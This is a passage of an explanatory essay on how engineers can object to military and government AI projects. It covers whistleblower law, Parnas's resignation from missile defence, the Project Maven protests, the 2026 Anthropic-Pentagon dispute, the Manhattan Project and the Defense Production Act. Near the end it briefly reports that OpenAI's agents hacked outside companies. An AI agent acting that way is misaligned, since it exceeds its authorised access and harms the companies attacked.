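Civil servants have a similar law, section 2302 of Title 5, which protects disclosures to a wider audience. They can speak to the press unless a statute forbids the disclosure or an executive order keeps the information secret for national defence or foreign affairs. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post that a shortage of officers was making parks and roads less safe. Her agency suspended and later dismissed her. The test of nature, likelihood and timing comes from a court decision in her case. She won her job back in 2011.

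The civil service law does not treat disagreement with a lawful policy as whistleblowing. To be protected as a whistleblower, an engineer who objects to a properly signed risk acceptance therefore needs evidence of more than a poor trade-off, such as test results that the signing official never saw. The law also protects a civil servant who refuses an order to break a law, rule or regulation, but not one who refuses a lawful order because it is dangerous.

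### Classified information and proposed laws

Most evidence about a targeting system is classified, which rules out giving it to newspapers. A civil servant can take it to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, the agency that investigates reprisals. They can also take some of it to Congress if it reveals no intelligence sources or methods. Section 4701 gives contractors' employees no new right to disclose classified information. It also does not cover disclosures about an intelligence agency's activities that an employee discovered while working for that agency under contract. In practice, the engineer must find a permitted recipient with the right clearance, who may know nothing about machine learning.

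Employers can also punish an engineer for whistleblowing by targeting the engineer's security clearance, which most of this work requires. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court left the merits of clearance decisions largely to the executive branch. Later laws forbid agencies to revoke a clearance as a reprisal, but an engineer who challenges a revocation usually does so through an internal government process, while out of work.

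Employees of AI companies that sell nothing to the government also lack section 4701 protection, and training a dangerous model may not break any law. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees and contractors who report security flaws or dangers in AI systems. They could complain to the Department of Labor and then sue, and companies could not use contracts to waive those rights. California has already enacted a narrower law, in force since January 2026, which mainly covers staff who work on catastrophic risks at the largest developers. Its threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so the misidentification of a single ambulance would fall far below it.

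Requiring suppliers to report faults would spare engineers some of this. Pentagon contractors must already report cyber incidents affecting protected defence information within 72 hours, but that rule does not cover a model's own mistakes. A similar rule for serious model errors would routinely bring the engineers' findings to the Pentagon, though the Pentagon would first have to send the developer any errors from a deployed model.

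### David Parnas and missile defence

Whistleblower laws do little for an engineer who thinks the whole project is a mistake. Resigning is then the obvious choice, and an expert who publicly gives good reasons for leaving can start an argument that the project's managers cannot settle privately.

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative was to use sensors and weapons, many of them in space, to track thousands of warheads and decoys and shoot down the warheads. Computers would have to manage the battle because it would last well under an hour. In 1985 the programme appointed David Parnas, a leading software engineer, to a panel advising on the computing. Parnas had advised the US Navy for years and had no general objection to military work. He resigned in June, giving up fees of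 $1,000 a day, and sent the programme eight short essays explaining why.

He published them that autumn as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. The argument starts with how software differs from other engineering products. A bridge that holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will almost certainly hold 15. Software has no such continuity, so two successful tests are weak evidence that an untested case between them will work. A program whose behaviour depends on 40 yes-or-no conditions has about 1.1 trillion possible combinations, which would take about 35 years to test at 1,000 a second.

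Programmers usually deal with faults by releasing software, watching it fail in use and repairing it. Parnas argued that missile defence ruled out every step of this process. Nobody could know the enemy's weapons and decoys in advance, or predict which of the system's computers and sensors would still be working under attack. Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear war as a test, and in a real one nobody would have time to find and fix a fault. The 3/n rule, which puts an upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without failure, gives no useful bound for a system that has had no realistic trials.

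He also considered techniques that might rescue the project. Better programming methods would reduce errors without eliminating them. Mathematical proof could show that a program matched its specification, but nobody could show that the specification correctly described an unknown enemy. He thought the AI of the time, which relied on rules of thumb, would be harder to trust than ordinary programs. He concluded that nobody could ever have good reason to rely on the software, though he did not claim that it could never work.

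The rest of the panel, later known as the Eastport Study Group, replied that the software was feasible if the programme built many battle stations that could fight largely on their own, instead of one tightly connected system. It argued that testers could then examine one station thoroughly and draw conclusions about the whole system. Parnas answered that an error could still spread because the stations would have to share information about targets, and that even a single station would face the same unknown enemy. Supporters also cited the telephone network, an enormous computer system that rarely failed, but that network carried real calls every day, and engineers could learn from this use and make repairs.

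Other supporters said that even an imperfect defence would deter an attack by making its result uncertain. This is a better reply because it does not require fully trusted software, but it gives up Reagan's stated goal, which is what Parnas had called unattainable. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, largely agreed with Parnas, judging that there was a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war.

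Parnas's resignation did not stop the programme, and spending had reached roughly $30 billion by 1993. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush reduced its aim to stopping a limited strike of up to about 200 warheads. Two years later the Clinton administration closed the Strategic Defense Initiative and moved its work to a new organisation that concentrated on shorter-range missiles. The end of the Soviet Union, the cost, and trouble with the weapons probably influenced these decisions more than anything Parnas wrote. But his essays gave Congress a technical argument from someone who had seen the programme from inside and could not be dismissed as a pacifist.

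Parnas also had advantages that most engineers lack. He was a consultant with a university post, so he lost a fee but kept his salary, and he could make his argument without classified facts. A staff engineer who resigns may lose health insurance and unvested shares, and remains bound by secrecy agreements. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit papers included a threat that departing employees would lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

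### Google and Project Maven

A company can replace one engineer more easily than several thousand. In early 2018 Google's staff learned that the company was supplying AI to Project Maven to help analyse drone video. About 4,000 of them, roughly one in 20, signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war", and asked him to cancel the project and promise never to build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned.

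Nine Google engineers refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that would have isolated sensitive government data from other customers' data. Google needed the feature to compete for more secret work, but managers postponed it. The engineers had scarce skills and a specific task to refuse, so they had an effect that thousands of signatures alone might not have had.

On June 1 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. The staff had won almost everything they asked for, although the company said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

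In their letter, Google employees objected to Project Maven's purpose on moral grounds. They did not claim that the software mislabelled vehicles or that the Pentagon had skipped a test, so a promise of better testing would not have satisfied them. The protest is therefore good evidence that employees can change what a company sells, but weaker evidence about whether they can delay an unsafe product until someone fixes it.

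Palantir and other companies took over the work on Maven. By the end of 2022 Google was again one of the Pentagon's main cloud suppliers, sharing a contract worth up to $9 billion with three other companies. In February 2025 it removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after adopting it. The employees had no contract or law with which to enforce the ban. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law.

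Legal protection for collective refusal is weak. American labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but a protest about what a customer does with the product may fall outside it. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Federal civil servants cannot strike, but they can sign a petition, as scientists on the atomic bomb project did in 1945.

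### Employee action in 2026

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon set off a new round of protest, this time across companies. As Hegseth's February 27 deadline approached, staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter titled *We Will Not Be Divided*. More than 300 people from Google and more than 60 from OpenAI had signed by that day, and the numbers kept growing. They asked their employers to refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused, and argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that its rivals would give in.

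OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement that night. Within days, after criticism from staff, customers and the public, its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed and said it was adding terms against the deliberate surveillance of Americans. The staff's criticism contributed to this change, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics work at OpenAI, resigned on March 7. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they had received. She supported using AI in national security, so her complaint was about how the company had reached its decision.

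On March 9 more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. Signing as individuals, they argued that the Pentagon could simply have cancelled the contract and bought another model, and that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from discussing the risks of AI openly. They also argued that while no law governs these uses, the limits developers place on their own systems are an important safeguard. A court brief has an advantage over a petition here because a judge must consider the dispute and the signatories do not need their employers to agree.

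At Google the pressure achieved less. In late April 2026 more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work, arguing that the company could not see how the Pentagon used its models on classified networks and so could not prevent harmful uses. The press reported the next day that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on those networks for any lawful purpose. The agreement reportedly included language against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful operations. A larger protest in 2018, when Google was a smaller company, had ended a much less sensitive contract.

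### Whether refusal only moves the work

Critics of refusal say that the Pentagon will get its software anyway, from people who worry less about it. Their best example is Project Maven, which kept growing after Google left. A careful engineer who stays can at least improve the tests, and a replacement might never ask how the software handles ambulances.

Part of this is clearly right. If five companies could each do a job, and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing it, there would still be about a 67% chance that at least one accepted. The 2026 open letter was an attempt to avoid this by getting the companies to decide together, but it failed within a day, when OpenAI signed a deal.

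The claim that the replacement will be less careful is harder to support, because public sources do not compare the errors of Google's Maven models with those of their successors. Palantir may have done worse, or better, since it wanted the work and had years of experience with military users. Google's staff might have caught more faults by staying, but only if their managers and the Pentagon had listened. An engineer who has just been overruled has some reason to doubt that later warnings will be heeded.

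Refusal can also change a project without ending it. Testers may learn something while the customer looks for a new supplier. If the best engineers are scarce, the customer may accept conditions to keep them, as OpenAI's revised terms suggest. These benefits depend on what the engineers ask for. If they refuse to build any weapons, a willing competitor can take the whole job, but a demand for a winter test before deployment would delay the customer by a few weeks and be easier to meet than to evade.

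Another reason to refuse does not depend on consequences. Parnas thought it would be professionally irresponsible to take money for a system he believed could not be trusted, even if someone else took his place. Similarly, a doctor who refuses to certify an unfit pilot has not failed just because a second doctor signs. This is a sound reason for an individual to refuse, but the refusal does not protect the pilot's passengers unless the second doctor has to read what the first one wrote.

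## When the government runs or commandeers the project

A company can turn down a Pentagon contract if it dislikes the terms, and an engineer who disagrees with the company's decision can look for another employer. Both have less choice if the government builds the system itself or orders a company to supply it. The best-documented American example of a government project is the Manhattan Project, in which the US Army built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

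### General Groves and Los Alamos

In September 1942 the Army put Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had been overseeing construction of the Pentagon, in charge of the Manhattan Project. Groves controlled the money, sites, contracts and security. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the scientific work and reported to Groves. The University of California ran the laboratory under a contract with the Army, so most of its physicists were outside the military chain of command, much like a contractor's engineers today.

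Groves had first planned to commission the scientists as Army officers. Oppenheimer agreed and expected to become a lieutenant colonel. Two physicists he wanted to recruit, Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, objected that research depends on open argument and that military rank would hinder it. In February 1943 Groves and James Conant, a senior government science adviser, offered Oppenheimer a compromise. The laboratory would be civilian during its early experiments, and its scientists would become officers when large, dangerous tests began, no earlier than January 1944.

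When Bacher accepted a post at the laboratory, he told Oppenheimer to treat his acceptance letter as a resignation effective the day the laboratory became military. The Army never took the planned second step of making it military, and Bacher stayed until the end of the war. His threat to resign is one likely reason the Army held back, though Groves may simply have seen that the civilian arrangement worked. Bacher was in a strong position because he was hard to replace, set his condition before he joined, and asked for something that hindered the project very little.

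Leaving the project later was harder. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, decided to leave in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb. He wrote in 1985 that security officers had accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and that he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

### Secrecy and safety

In his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, Groves called compartmentalisation the heart of security, meaning that each person should know only what their job required. Oppenheimer won an exception for Los Alamos, where senior scientists discussed the whole problem at a weekly meeting, but the rule still applied between sites.

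Secrecy nearly caused an accident at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, told the story in a 1975 talk. The plant's managers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and that they would never keep that much in one place. Nobody had told them that a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction when it is dissolved in water, which slows the neutrons. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos saw workers handling tanks of uranium solution and warned of the danger. Feynman then went to Oak Ridge and said that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless its engineers learned how the reaction worked. An officer thought it over for a few minutes and agreed.

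The officer's decision shows an advantage of military control, since one person could change the rule on the spot. But the engineers at Oak Ridge could not have asked for the missing information, because they did not know it existed.

Groves also heard warnings about fallout before the first bomb test, code-named Trinity. James Nolan, a Los Alamos doctor, brought him a plan for evacuating nearby residents if necessary. Groves feared that an evacuation would attract the press and reportedly asked Nolan whether he was some kind of propagandist for the Hearst newspapers. But he accepted the plan, and soldiers with trucks stood by during the test on July 16, 1945. Fallout drifted over ranches, but the Army evacuated nobody. Five days later the project's chief doctor, Stafford Warren, advised Groves to hold future tests of that kind at a site with no residents within 150 miles.

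The scientists could be careless too. In August 1945 Harry Daghlian, a Los Alamos physicist, dropped a brick onto an experiment with a plutonium core and received a fatal dose of radiation. Nine months later Louis Slotin had a similar accident with the same core and also died. He had reportedly ignored a warning from Enrico Fermi, one of the project's leading physicists. The laboratory stopped doing such experiments by hand only after the second accident.

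### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

The Manhattan Project's best-known dissenters objected to how the government would use the bomb. James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had left Nazi Germany, joined the project's Chicago laboratory on the condition that he could put his views to someone at the highest level of government if the United States came close to having a bomb before anyone else.

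In June 1945 Franck chaired a committee of seven scientists at Chicago. The Franck Report warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy trust in the United States and set off an arms race. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to international observers in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington with Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago work. Secretary of War Henry Stimson was unavailable, so they left it with his office. Compton attached a letter saying the report had overlooked the lives using the bomb might save.

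The government had a panel of four scientific advisers on the bomb: Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. On June 16 they reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and that scientists had no special competence in the political and military questions. There is no good evidence that President Harry Truman ever saw the Franck Report.

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, next wrote a petition to the president. He and 69 others at Chicago asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities. Szilard also sent copies to Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer opposed circulating it. William Lanouette's biography of Szilard, *Genius in the Shadows* (1992), follows the petition through official channels.

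| Date in 1945 | The petition | The bomb |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | Szilard dates the final version | The Trinity test took place the day before |
| July 19 | Szilard gives it to Compton | |
| July 24 | Compton sends it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, a deputy of Groves | |
| July 25 | Nichols sends it to Groves | The Army orders its bomber force to use the bomb after about August 3 |
| August 1 | Groves sends it to Stimson's office | |
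| August 6 | Truman has not seen it | An American bomber destroys Hiroshima |

Groves kept the petition for a week while the order to use the bomb was already in force. Gordon Arneson, an aide in Stimson's office, later recorded that officials saw no point in sending the petition to the White House because the question was settled. When Szilard tried to publish it after the war, the Army classified it as secret.

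Compton had also ordered a poll of 150 scientists at Chicago. The most popular option, with 46%, was a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender. Compton told Nichols that he preferred this option too. But "military demonstration" could mean bombing an empty bay or a naval base, so it is hard to say what the scientists had voted for.

Truman might still have decided to use the bomb if he had read everything the Chicago scientists wrote. His advisers knew about intercepted Japanese messages and the plans for an invasion, which the scientists did not. But the scientists' ignorance was partly due to compartmentalisation, so it is a weak reason for not showing the president what they wrote. Groves wanted to use the bomb, so he should not have decided when to forward their petition.

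### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

In October 1945 two members of Congress, Andrew May and Edwin Johnson, introduced a bill that War Department lawyers had written. The May-Johnson bill would have given control of atomic energy to a part-time commission of nine and a powerful administrator. Serving military officers could have held any of these posts. People who broke the security rules could have gone to prison for ten years.

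Oppenheimer supported the bill, to the dismay of many younger scientists. They travelled to Washington, formed a federation and lobbied Congress and the press, and Truman withdrew his support. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five full-time civilian members. A committee of officers could object to the commission's decisions on military matters, and the service secretaries could refer its objections to the president.

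The scientists won on who would be in charge but lost on secrecy, partly because news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while Congress was debating the bill. Under the new law, information about atomic weapons was secret from the moment anyone thought of it and stayed secret unless the commission released it. The maximum penalty for disclosing it with intent to harm the United States was death. The FBI had to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of anyone who wanted access.

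The commission took over on January 1, 1947, with Bacher as its only scientist. The University of California kept running Los Alamos. Civilians now had custody of the bombs. Truman refused to give the military custody in 1948, but transfers began in 1951. Scientists also advised the commission through a formal committee chaired by Oppenheimer. In 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, and the commissioners agreed by three votes to two. Unlike the 1945 petition, this advice reached Truman before he decided, but he ordered the work to go ahead.

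Oppenheimer later lost his security clearance, partly because of his advice. In 1954 the civilian commissioners voted four to one to take it away. The board that had heard the case found him loyal, but it counted his attitude to the hydrogen bomb against him. The Department of Energy cancelled the commissioners' decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

Civilian control did not settle the safety question either. In 1951 the commission began testing bombs in Nevada about 65 miles from Las Vegas, less than half the distance Warren had recommended. The commission both developed the weapons and judged whether their fallout was acceptable. In 1974 Congress abolished it and moved regulation of civilian reactors to the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

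### What the Defense Production Act can require

The government relies on private suppliers for most other goods, but it can still push ahead of their other customers. Groves did this in his first week on the Manhattan Project, when he demanded the top priority rating for scarce materials. The head of the War Production Board refused, then granted the rating after Groves said he would have to tell the president that the project should end because the board would not cooperate.

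The Defense Production Act has been the main law for this purpose since 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three active parts. Title I lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize federal contracts. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production, and Title VII contains definitions and various other powers. President Biden issued an order under Title VII that made AI companies report on their training and safety tests, but the government has since rescinded it. Hegseth's threat to Anthropic in February 2026 probably referred to Title I.

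*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) divides Title I of the Defense Production Act into two powers. The first lets the government have its orders filled before other customers' orders for a product the company already sells. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software. The second lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary, or make a company accept a contract. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have said little about its limits.

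Suppose the Pentagon placed a priority order for the drone-video model with the ambulance fault. The developer would have to serve the Pentagon before its commercial customers. The Commerce Department's regulation lists reasons for rejecting such an order, and danger to the public is not one of them. But a company must reject a delivery date it cannot meet and offer the earliest date it can. If fixing and testing the model would take until March, the engineers could say so. The Pentagon could then ask for the faulty model in December instead.

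The Defense Production Act gives a company some protection if people sue it over what the government made it do. The manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide the military sprayed in Vietnam, produced it to a government formula under contracts backed by the Act. Veterans who blamed it for their illnesses sued, and the companies settled for $180 million in 1984. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to reimburse two of them. The court said the Act could have given them a defence at trial but did not entitle them to reimbursement.

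### Removing the limits or retraining the model

Rozenshtein considers two orders the Pentagon might have given Anthropic. One would have required the company to supply Claude without the two limits in its contract. The government would argue that this is the same model on different terms, and that the president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he chooses. Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no version without them. Under the regulation, a company may normally refuse to supply something it does not already supply, or to sell to a buyer who rejects its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks neither side is certain to win, but that the broad language on allocation favors the government.

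The other order would have required Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks. The government's case for this order is weaker because a retrained model looks like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, has argued that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily make. Federal agencies have taken the opposite view. The government could also point out that the Act's definition of services covers developing a critical technology.

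Courts would have two other reasons to hesitate. They tend to doubt that an old, ambiguous law gives the executive a huge new power, and an order to retrain a model might violate the First Amendment if training is a form of expression, a question the Supreme Court has not settled. Rozenshtein compares the dispute with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one request, but the FBI was relying on a much vaguer law than the Defense Production Act.

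An order that only removed the contract terms would leave Claude Gov's trained-in refusals in place. If the government ordered Anthropic to retrain the model, the D.C. Circuit majority's view that training in refusals alters a model's design might help the company resist. That view supports the argument that a model without the refusals would be a different product.

Other critics thought the threat itself was improper. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it executive overreach. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress had passed the Act to mobilise industry in emergencies. An expert quoted in the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* said that the government had never used the Act to make a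 company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate terms of service.

In the end the Pentagon did not use the Act, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026). If it had, Anthropic would probably have complied under protest, since defying the Act is a crime, and asked a court for an emergency order. Rozenshtein notes that a credible threat can change a company's behaviour even if the government never issues an order.

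An order under the Act would bind Anthropic but not its engineers, who could still resign. This gives them some leverage over retraining, because few people know how to do it well. But if the most careful engineers leave, those who remain would have to remove the model's refusals and check for side effects, and Title I doesn't require anyone to test the result before soldiers use it.

### Renewal and amendment

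Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress extends it, and lately Congress has done so for a few months at a time. The main powers expired on September 30, 2025. In November, Congress restored them until January 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The next defence act extended them to September 30, 2026. A stopgap funding law that the president signed on September 2, 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026) extended them again to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026).

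In late November, Congress was expected to write another stopgap spending law before that deadline, according to Defense Daily's *White House Seeks Exemptions In Next CR For Munitions Boosts*. The Act would need its own clause in that law, as it had in September.

A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. It would also limit the use of Title I to national emergencies declared by the president, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The new limit might not have protected Anthropic, because the president decides when to declare a national emergency.

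Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, proposed a more direct protection in March. His amendment would have stopped agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology in ways that could harm Americans. The committee rejected it 25 to 16, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026).

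### Proposals for a government-led AI project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government-led programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. The commission also proposed long-term contracts for AI companies and the top priority rating under the Defense Production Act. The recommendation did not address whether the technical staff could publish, object or stop a training run.

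Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had been more explicit that June. In *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the government would bring the leading researchers together at a secure site by 2027 or 2028. He expected strict vetting and clearances, constant monitoring, compartmentalized information and less freedom to leave. His main reason was that a foreign power could otherwise steal the models. He also thought that a comfortable lead would allow a project to slow down and work on safety. Under his plan, a chain of command ending with the president would have the power to pause the work.

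Others favour government control because they distrust the companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) argues that oligarchs should not own a technology he considers a weapon of mass destruction. Nationalisation would give voters some control over who runs a project. It would not by itself give the project's engineers anyone to hear their warnings, which the scientists at Chicago lacked even though they worked for an elected government.

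Adam Thierer opposes government control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writing that every major technological revolution brings the same calls for political control in the name of safety and security. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, argued in 2024 that merging the Western AI projects into one would concentrate too much power, and that it was unclear whether a merger would reduce racing between countries.

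A single project would also leave engineers who resign over safety with fewer options. Someone who leaves OpenAI today can join Anthropic and describe publicly at least some of what went wrong. If there were only one project, they may have nowhere else to do the work, and would face secrecy laws as well as a company's confidentiality agreement. Supporters can fairly answer that a single project makes a pause easier because nobody has to persuade competitors to stop at the same time, but this helps only if the person with the power to pause wants to hear about problems.

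A project designed with 1945 in mind could let staff send a safety objection directly to an official outside the programme, who would have to answer before the next training run. It could also give a technical authority the right to halt that run until the answer arrives. Neither measure would require making the objection public.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. The comparison is particularly misleading about staff.

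The Army owned the Manhattan Project almost from the start and was its only customer. AI companies, by contrast, already employ the researchers, own the models and sell them to millions of people. A government that took over would have to keep staff who had chosen to work for private employers. Many of them are foreign citizens. The Manhattan Project also relied on foreign-born scientists, including Fermi, Franck and Szilard, but they were helping to fight a war that most of them thought had to be won.

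An AI model is also easier to copy than a bomb. Building a bomb required enormous plants and scarce uranium or plutonium, which the government could guard. Training a leading AI model requires enormous data centres, but anyone who steals the finished model can copy it. This strengthens the argument for tight security and increases the pressure to keep engineers from talking to outsiders.

Finally, cutting engineers off from the people who use their work would do more damage with an AI model than it did with the bomb in 1945. The dissenters of 1945 feared what would happen if the bomb worked, while engineers who object to a model often fear that it will not work as its users expect. A reasonable summary of what a bomb does is enough for officials to decide whether to use it, but with a model they also need to know how it fails.

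### American steps by late 2026

By late November 2026 the government had not announced that it was taking over an AI developer or ordering one to supply a model. The closest thing to a national project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to work with its national laboratories to build an AI platform for scientific research. It compares the effort's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but companies take part by agreement and their staff still work for them. According to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, several leading developers have committed $2.4 billion of computing to the mission.

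The government's recent use of the Defense Production Act for weapons has also been cooperative. In June 2026, Trump invoked a section that lets companies make voluntary agreements with the government, so that munitions makers could discuss shortages together, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

Townhall reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the industry to slow down, or "pace the frontier", after OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies in July. At the White House in September, the developers agreed to place third-party evaluators inside their laboratories. An engineer with a safety concern could then approach someone who does not answer to the company's managers. The evaluators would be most useful if they could also report what they heard to the government, but the agreement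 is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.
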